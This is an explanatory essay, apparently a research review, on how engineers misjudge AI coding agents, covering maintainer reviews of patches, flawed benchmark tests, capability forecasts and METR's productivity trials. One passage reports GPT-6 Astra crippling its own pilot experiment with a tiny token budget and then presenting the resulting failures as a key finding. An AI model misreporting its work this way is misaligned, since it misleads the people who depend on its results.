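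The AI patches, too, may have been rejected over details. To check, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were still only about half of the grader's, so small complaints don't explain the gap.

The figure doesn't cleanly measure how often maintainers disagree. The people who originally merged these patches had the project's automated checks and the surrounding discussion, and could ask for changes before merging. The sample also contains no human patches that the projects had rejected, so it can't show how often a second maintainer would accept a patch that the first had turned down. No two maintainers in the study judged the same patch. Scikit-learn had two maintainers, but METR divided the patches between them at random.

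The adjusted gap between the grader and the maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing, so nobody can tell whether pytest's larger gap comes from higher standards, weaker tests or a stricter reviewer. With four different maintainers, the headline figure could have been noticeably different.

### One attempt, and older models

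Each agent in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. If a maintainer objects only that a function is too long and ignores the project's naming conventions, an agent might well fix both in a minute. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write patches maintainers would accept, and it expects that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The study therefore fairly represents what happens if someone submits an agent's first draft, but not what the agent could produce with a competent person directing it.

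The reviewing conditions were also somewhat artificial. The projects' automated checks didn't work on the old versions of the code, so maintainers couldn't see test results or style warnings, although METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The changes were small, and the human patches averaged about 17 changed lines. Larger changes give reviewers more design decisions to object to.

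The most important limit today is the age of the models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has graded work by much newer models by hand, though most of that work isn't code. Its staff give models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and mark the results against the standard they expect of a colleague. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

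*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% still means a failed task. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment ran and produced results, so a test that checked only for a completed run would have passed it.

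Newer versions were available to test by November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

These results are less damning than they sound. Epoch had earlier removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and removing the tasks that models have mastered will always make them look unready. The models also did better on well-defined work, including coding, than on open-ended work. A standard of 100% may also be too strict. In METR's study, a third of the merged human patches failed a second review, so some of the staff's own finished work would probably fail one too.

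### When the tests reject good code

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is the most thorough attempt to measure how often engineers think a benchmark's tests are at fault. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged it from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis.

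The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% falls between the percentages these counts represent. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

Many of the faults would make a good patch fail, as in the Django example, and some task descriptions point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers and the agents differed most on this last fault. It was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. METR's maintainers also noticed what tests had failed to check when they found bugs in patches that had passed.

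Szych and Schwerk encountered overly strict tests in their much smaller study of programs that build a family tree of species. Their prompt asked for a similarity score "for each pair of species". Some programs also compared each species with itself, which the prompt didn't rule out but the reference solution didn't do. No program passed the test of these scores. None passed the test of the distances between the tree's branches either, which the prompt hadn't explained how to calculate.

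In any study that uses tests as its ground truth, errors in the tests look like errors by the engineers. Suppose that 60 of 100 patches are good, and that an engineer who never makes mistakes accepts exactly those 60. The tests wrongly fail 10 of the good patches and wrongly pass 10 of the bad ones. The engineer would then appear to have accepted 10 of the 40 failing patches, a false acceptance rate of 25%, and rejected 10 of the 60 passing patches, a false rejection rate of 17%.

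Overly strict tests might also have inflated METR's gap, since METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch the grader had failed. When METR checked the 31 failed patches, it found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 issues. This is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because METR hadn't chosen the patches at random, and a sample of 27 issues is compatible with a rate of up to about 19%. At that rate, the average model's unadjusted score from maintainers would rise by about eight points. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that overly strict tests are common on some tasks.

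Each benchmark's tests have to be checked individually. Epoch AI has started publishing reviews of other groups' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that in the four new reviews that reached a verdict, Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed.

### Do complaints about quality predict trouble?

A maintainer who rejects working code because it is hard to read is predicting that the code will slow somebody down later. Whether maintainers underrate this code or benchmarks overrate it depends on how often that prediction is right.

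Automated measures of code quality aren't conclusive, because their results can differ from developers' judgments. Szych and Schwerk ran all nine of their programs through SonarQube, a tool that checks code for known bad patterns. Every program got the top grade for security, reliability and maintainability, including the seven that didn't run until a developer fixed them by hand. SonarQube found the most problems in Claude's programs, although never more than 11 in one program, yet most of the developers preferred to work on Claude's code.

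Those developers had rated one program from each model on 14 aspects, such as whether names made their purpose clear, whether comments helped, whether the code did unnecessary work, and how easy the code would be to modify. A pattern-matching tool can reveal little about most of these. But a developer who says code would be easy to modify is also only predicting, and Szych and Schwerk didn't ask anyone to modify it.

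An earlier experiment, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), tested whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. Developers first added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistance and some without. New developers were then randomly assigned to extend the resulting code without any AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professionals. If AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, the developers who were given it should have taken longer than those given code written without AI.

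The second developers were slightly faster with the AI-assisted code, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The code also scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, an automated measure that takes off points for more than 25 kinds of bad coding pattern. That difference was significant only when the first developer was a habitual AI user.

METR's maintainers could still have had good reason to worry. In the first phase of the study by Borg and colleagues, developers used code completion and chat tools in late 2024, and none handed the whole task to an agent. They presumably fixed or discarded some of the model's suggestions, so the code had already had some human review. The study also compared AI-assisted code with unassisted code, while judging the maintainers' concerns requires comparing code they reject with code they accept. Researchers could do this by taking patches that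 pass the tests, some rejected by maintainers on quality and some accepted, and having other developers extend them without knowing which is which.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The share of pull requests that got any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer had fallen from about 39% to 21%.

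Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. If human reviewers had been blocking a lot of seriously faulty code, reverts should have become more common. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

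He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company decided which changes to label as AI-written, and those may have been the safer ones. Revert rates also don't capture the problems that maintainers complain about most. Nobody reverts a change because it is long-winded or duplicates an existing function, but the next developer takes longer to understand it. The revert rate would stay flat if the complaints about quality were mostly a matter of taste, but also if they were justified and the consequences hadn't appeared yet.

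However, in the same data, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times its earlier level at the rate of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The extra fixes may have cleared a backlog of old bugs or repaired new ones introduced by AI-written code. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no records of the underlying issues.

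Thinner review also makes maintainers' decisions a less reliable measure of AI-written code. METR warns that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code, and in some projects maintainers may hardly be applying a standard at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviewing of the rest. Where this happens, a merge is no longer good evidence that an experienced engineer has read the patch.

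## From a few outputs to an opinion of the whole model

An engineer who has judged a few of a model's outputs still has to guess how it would do on other tasks. That guess is fairly safe with a human colleague, because a programmer who can track down a bug that appears once in ten thousand runs can almost certainly write a loop, and one who can't write a loop won't find the bug. A model's strengths follow a less familiar pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls AI capabilities "jagged" because they vary so much between tasks and contexts. An engineer can therefore judge those few outputs correctly and still misjudge how well the model would do on other work.

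### What one answer tells people about the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this guess. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 sets on subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. They recruited the respondents through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and didn't select them for knowledge of software.

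For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. A small language model could predict fairly well which pairs would change someone's mind. It predicted that a wrong answer changes people's expectations 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can do worse in practice if people misjudge what to use it for. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who concludes that the second model can do all mathematics will give it single-variable problems too, and may get more wrong answers than a user of the weaker model.

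They tested this on eight models, using the predicted expectations in place of real users. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. The second result is weak evidence, because GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions, a gap that small could well be noise.

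### Projecting human difficulty onto the model

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain such mistakes by the way people judge each other. We tend to assume that success depends on a person's ability and on how hard the task is. A success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and a failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. This works for people, and standardised tests rely on it. It misleads when someone assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the model. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that someone expects a task to have for an AI as

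λ*h* + (1 − λ)*m*

where *h* is its difficulty for humans, *m* is its real difficulty for the model, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the person projects.

Researchers collected 414 multiple-choice questions from school mathematics tests and defined a question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its accuracy was unrelated to how difficult people found the questions. Yet 911 Prolific users predicted that it would get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. Their average prediction of 80% was almost exactly right, but they overrated the model on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones.

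Participants then saw one result and revised their prediction for a different, hard question. A success on one of the hardest questions raised the prediction by an estimated 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy question lowered it by an estimated 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

More evidence doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between giving a question to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI answered 66% of both the easy and the hard questions correctly, while people answered 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard questions. But 34% of participants ended up using the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. A 12-point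 difference is hard to notice over 30 easy questions, so chance probably led some participants to use the AI for everything, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

A more recent experiment found a smaller effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams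 lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The experiment could have missed an effect of two or three cents, which is about the effect of two additional failures. Participants' general opinion of AI did depend significantly on which diagrams the tool had failed. They also saw ten results and a summary, so they could learn the tool's pattern instead of guessing it from one answer. Outside software, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that missing a barely visible person near the tracks lowered an AI's rating by about 30 points. Missing someone a human would easily have seen lowered it by about 12 more, so most of the drop came from the error itself rather than from how obvious it was.

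### Two engineers, one output each

None of these experiments tested engineers on code, but the same reasoning is easy to follow in an invented example. An engineer asks a model for a function that reports whether a date falls on a weekend:

```python
def is_weekend(date):
    return date.weekday() in (6, 7)
```

Python's `weekday()` counts from 0 on Monday, so Saturday is 5 and Sunday is 6. The function treats Saturday as a working day and checks for a 7, which `weekday()` never returns. A second engineer gives the same model a bug that the team has been unable to fix for weeks, in which two payments arriving at the same moment overwrite each other. The model finds the cause and fixes it.

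Both engineers initially thought the model was as likely to resemble a strong programmer as a weak one. In their experience, a strong programmer gets 99% of easy tasks and 61% of hard tasks right, while a weak one gets 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard tasks right. On an even mix of easy and hard tasks, the strong programmer would succeed 80% of the time and the weak one 40%, so both engineers expected the model to succeed 60% of the time.

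A weak programmer is 30 times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy task. After seeing the model fail one, the first engineer is 97% sure that it is weak and expects it to succeed 41% of the time. A strong programmer is about six times as likely as a weak one to fix the payment bug, so the second engineer, who saw the model fix it, raises the expected success rate to 74%.

Now suppose that how hard a task is for humans doesn't affect whether this model gets it right. The model gets 80% of tasks right if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. The weekend error is then only three times as likely from a weak model as from a strong one, so the first engineer's estimate should have fallen to 50%. The second engineer's should have risen to 67%. The engineers end up 33 points apart when their evidence justifies a gap of about 17.

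The estimates of 41% and 74% would be right if a task's difficulty for humans predicted the model's success as well as it predicts a programmer's. Whether the engineers have overreacted therefore depends on how well difficulty for humans predicts what models can do.

### How well human difficulty predicts success at coding

*PerfArena* (2026) tested models on 99 problems from LeetCode, a practice site that labels its problems easy, medium or hard. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) sorted contest problems by both difficulty and type. The table shows the share of problems that some of the models solved.

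| Model | Problems | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | LeetCode | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | LeetCode | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | LeetCode | 99% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Contest problems about graphs | 93% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Contest problems needing dynamic programming | 87% | 20% |

In the bottom rows, a problem's difficulty for humans strongly predicts whether a model will solve it, so it is reasonable to expect models to struggle where people do. Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT's accuracy on school mathematics didn't vary with human difficulty, but that isn't a general rule. On LeetCode, human difficulty predicts almost nothing about the best models' results because they solve nearly every problem.

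The type of problem also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved more than twice as many of the hard graph problems as of the hard dynamic programming problems (which are solved by combining the answers to smaller, overlapping problems). In *PerfArena*, number theory was every model's worst category, or tied for worst. GPT-6 Astra solved 90% of the number theory problems, compared with 99% of the problems LeetCode labels hard, but there were only three number theory problems.

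Other research suggests that the problems models find hard are not always the ones people find hard. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found that failures were only weakly associated with the complexity of the solution on three of four coding benchmarks. All the models failed one problem because they mistook it for the textbook exercise of checking that brackets match. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before it writes anything can be used to predict whether it will succeed, and that difficulty measured this way differs systematically from difficulty for people.

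When coding agents surprise engineers in everyday work, it is often by failing at something that looks simple. In iximiuz's *Grounded take on agentic coding*, an engineer reports that a plain cloud storage client was surprisingly hard for both Claude Code and Codex. Someone who had seen those agents do harder work would have overrated them on that task.

### Too few trials and the wrong setup

Even an engineer who doesn't assume that models find the same tasks hard as people do needs more evidence than most people collect. If a model can complete 70% of the tasks in someone's job, about one in six engineers who try it on five tasks will see it complete all five, and another one in six will see it complete two or fewer. In AkitaOnRails' *AI Agents* (2026), a developer compares many models on one short programming problem and sensibly warns readers not to generalise to other projects.

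The tasks engineers see a model attempt are seldom a random sample either. Engineers who turn to a model only when they are stuck test it on their hardest work, and will underrate it for routine jobs. Those who mostly read about other people's successes will tend to overrate it. An engineer's opinion of a model also affects how much more of its work they see. Someone who abandons a model after a foolish error sees no more of its work, while someone who overrates it keeps using it and may discover the mistake. Underrating should therefore last longer than overrating, though none of these studies tested this on engineers.

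A poor result may also come from the setup. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026) separated a model's ability from the effect of its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and files. They concluded that the environment and the grading setup substantially affect measured performance. An engineer who pastes a function into a chat window without the rest of the codebase may be right about that way of working but still underrate what the model can do as an agent. This mistake may be getting smaller, since *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that the scaffold's design matters less as models improve.

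Engineers can't easily tell how much more of their work a model could do. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, a programmer estimates that agents' share of his coding effort rose from about 20% in August to 60% after new models came out that winter. He adds that agents might have been able to do more in both periods.

### Opinions formed on an older model

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, said AI agents "just don't work". In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but by December agents were writing 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He said the models still had faults, including making wrong assumptions without checking them and writing 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do.

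Karpathy's own explanation for his change of opinion is that the models changed. In a post that the developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". If so, his October verdict on the agents available then could have been fair, and his mistake was forecasting that they would need a decade. An engineer who heard that verdict in October and repeated it in February would have underrated the newer agents without misjudging any code.

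Max Woolf, another sceptic, changed his mind when he tried again, giving agents increasingly ambitious projects, from small scripts to a Rust version of much of scikit-learn (Willison, 2026). Opinions about which model is best go out of date even faster. Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) reports that the model considered best changed five times around November 2025, among models from three companies, and that people chose it mostly on "vibes".

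### Forecasts that were too high and too low

Forecasters write their opinions down with dates and numbers, so their errors are easier to check than engineers'. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most with a few years' experience in AI, who predicted what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
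|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing issues in Python projects) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |

The same group overestimated progress on one coding benchmark and underestimated it by 20 points on Cybench, a security benchmark. Based on the few dozen explanations people gave, Epoch AI thinks some underestimated Cybench scores because the benchmark looked hard, and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. That resembles assuming that tasks hard for people are also hard for models. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

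One striking result also moved opinion in the survey. Forecasts submitted after OpenAI announced its o3 model were generally more bullish, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*.

The forecasters may have overrated SWE-bench itself as much as the models. A model that failed all 82 tasks in which OpenAI's audit found serious flaws could score at most about 84%. Epoch AI doubts that flaws held the scores down, partly because 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model in Epoch's own runs. However, the models may have solved some of those by remembering the original fixes.

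*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, was further off. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's creators estimate that measurable progress overall ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They pushed back their forecasts of later milestones during 2025 and brought them forward again a few months later. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software work. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved that date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of newly tested models and partly because of a new version of METR's measurements.

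Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, was too cautious in her next forecast. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By February METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. The February estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, but she had other evidence too. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a compiler.

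Those larger projects had very precise specifications, and Cotra kept her forecast for them separate from the one for METR's vaguer tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar distinction. It revises earlier forecasts, predicting much stronger performance soon on huge software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. Its probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 also rose from about 15%, but is still only just under 30%.

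## How developers misjudge the time that AI saves them

Developers can run a patch to see whether it works, but they can't check whether AI saved them time, because they do each job only once and never find out how long it would have taken without AI. A randomised trial can estimate the difference by comparing average times over many jobs done with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR also asked the developers how much time they expected AI to save and, afterwards, how much they thought it had saved, so the trial tested their judgement as well as the tools.

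### The 2025 trial

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bug fixes, features and other changes, mostly of two hours or less, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task, allowing it on 136 and forbidding it on 110. When developers could use AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

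By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates. They took 34% longer on average, which makes AI look worse than it was. The researchers corrected for this by fitting the equation

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's estimate of the time needed without AI, and ε is random variation. The effect of AI on the time taken is then *e*^β − 1, which came to 19% more time. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% more.

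| Who judged, and when | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before starting | 24% less |
| The developers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed they had needed 80, but the measured effect implies 119. The outside experts' forecasts were further off, and none of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown.

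The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if AI added only 2% to their working time, the bottom of the interval, their estimate afterwards was 22 percentage points too favourable.

The developers seem to have ranked the tasks roughly correctly by how well they suited AI, but they expected AI to save time on many tasks where it slowed them down. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the biggest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

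### Why the work took longer

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* considers 20 possible reasons for the slowdown. It finds evidence for five and against six, and leaves nine open. The trial was too small to test so many explanations separately, so even the evidence for the five is only suggestive.

One of the five factors is overconfidence in AI. Developers were free not to use the tools, so anyone who had realized that AI was slowing them down could have stopped.

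Another factor is how well the developers knew their projects. The slowdown was larger on tasks in which they rated themselves experienced. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as saving a change) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours, although that is also only a self-report. The projects were probably harder for the models because they were large and depended on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd line had to stay for compatibility with older versions.

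The fifth reason is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they had often spent time reading, testing or editing the ones they rejected. The researchers also labelled screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds and analysed 84 hours of them. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, which would be about 11 minutes of the 119-minute job. Waiting took about 4%, or about 5 minutes, so it explains little of the slowdown by itself.

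Faulty timekeeping is an unlikely explanation. The developers reported their own times, but screen recordings of the same tasks showed almost the same slowdown (25%, compared with 24% from the reported times). The researchers also found little evidence that developers cheated or that an unfamiliar editor slowed them down.

It is less clear whether developers did more work on each task when they had AI. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16) or to wordier code. If they did more work, the 19% figure overstates how much AI slowed them down. However, developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

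It's also unclear whether lack of practice contributed to the slowdown. The slowdown didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with it was faster with AI, but may also have become slower without AI.

### Why the developers didn't notice

These reasons mostly concern why AI slowed the developers down. Explanations for why they still believed afterwards that it had saved time are more speculative.

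One participant, who has maintained a project of about a million lines since 2012, later described his 19 tasks. He noted a lot of wasted time on the AI tasks, such as when an agent got stuck in a loop over simple formatting errors. Yet he found repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. On the tasks without AI, he coded without distractions, partly because he was recording his screen.

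He had expected one of the AI tasks to take 30 minutes, and it took more than four hours. But he also overestimated the time for some tasks without AI and underestimated it for others, and he couldn't know whether the four-hour task would have taken even longer without help. When estimates for single tasks are that far off, developers probably can't notice an average effect of 19% just by working.

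Developers may also mistake less effort for less time. One participant in the trial said that working with AI felt like less effort, although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. The researchers doubted that misjudged speed was the only reason, so the developers may have valued something else about the tool.

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked some of 1,237 American adults to predict the time needed for short tasks, such as finding spelling mistakes or summarising an article, and had others do the tasks. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. Overall, AI made no significant difference to the time taken, though it lowered the effort people reported by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

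The researchers suggest that the lower effort may explain why people overestimate the time saved, but they didn't test this by varying effort while keeping time the same. The people making predictions also hadn't done the tasks, whereas METR's developers misjudged the time saved even after doing the work.

In an experiment from the same team's *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), participants did two tasks either with AI or alone, and then chose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to believe that it was faster. In another of the paper's experiments, easy tasks took about ten seconds longer with AI. So using a tool doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken belief about its speed, at least on tasks this short. A professional who uses a coding agent every day gets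 far more experience than these participants did, but doesn't necessarily get better feedback about how much time it saves.

### The follow-up and current tools

The slowdown measured in the 2025 trial doesn't describe current tools. The models in the trial are several generations old, and developers used them for one task at a time, mostly inside an editor. Many developers now run several agents at once.

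METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Estimated effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 of them, in the second experiment | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

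Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect. The signs are easy to misread. METR calls the middle result "a speedup of -18%", but the minus sign means that the work took less time.

METR thinks the real saving is probably larger, partly because some developers declined to take part. In addition, between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another did none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

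For example, suppose that a developer's tasks would all take the same time without AI, and that AI halves the time on a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves the developer 17% of their time overall. If the developer withholds the tasks that AI speeds up from the experiment, the results show no saving.

This argument assumes that AI helps most on the missing tasks. Developers held those tasks back because of their own expectations, which were much too optimistic in the first trial. But in that trial they were better at ranking tasks by how much time AI would save than at estimating the saving itself, and there is some sign of the same in the new data. TFD's (2026) reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a time saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and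 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no margins of error, so this is weak support.

TFD also estimated that the saving might be about 20% if half the developers and tasks were missing and AI helped most on those. This estimate depends on assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

Newer agents don't save time in every setting. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four industrial robot programmers on two days, eight weeks apart. The programmers were faster with an agent only when writing highly repetitive code. Because the company's data were confidential, the agent used a model small enough to run on a single local processor. It also had to work in a specialised robot language. Results with the agent improved by the second day, after the programmers had gained practice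 and the researchers had changed its setup. Four people are too few to show how common any of these results are.

### Do developers still overestimate the savings?

Engineers now report much larger gains than METR's developers did in 2025. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

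AI can make developers much faster at tasks that hardly matter. Someone might use it to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they wouldn't have built the dashboard at all. So a manager would probably be wrong to expect three times the useful output from a developer who claims to be three times as fast, even if the claim is true.

METR gives some reasons to think respondents exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group, although they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also put the gain in value in March 2025, during METR's first trial, at about 1.3 times. That trial found a slowdown, though it studied different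 people and measured time instead of value.

We don't know whether the 40-point gap has grown, shrunk or changed direction with current tools. When METR published the survey in May, it knew of only one study that had compared self-reported and measured gains in the same people on the same measure, and that was its own 2025 trial.

Comparisons between different studies can't show how far developers misjudge the time AI saves them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, puts self-reported and vendors' figures for AI's effect on productivity at the top of the range and independent measurements at the bottom, about 70 percentage points apart. But these figures measure different things, such as time per task and number of merged pull requests, so the 70-point gap doesn't measure developers' error.

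Activity logs have a similar problem. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said AI tools had raised their productivity. In editor logs, the number of characters typed rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. This is consistent with the survey, but developers can type more without getting more done, and the AI users may have differed from the non-users before they adopted AI.

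Estimates based on finished work tend to be too high. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time that the seven METR staff members actually spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the time savings. Epoch AI says its own similar estimates are too high because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently, so they would not have spent all the estimated hours.

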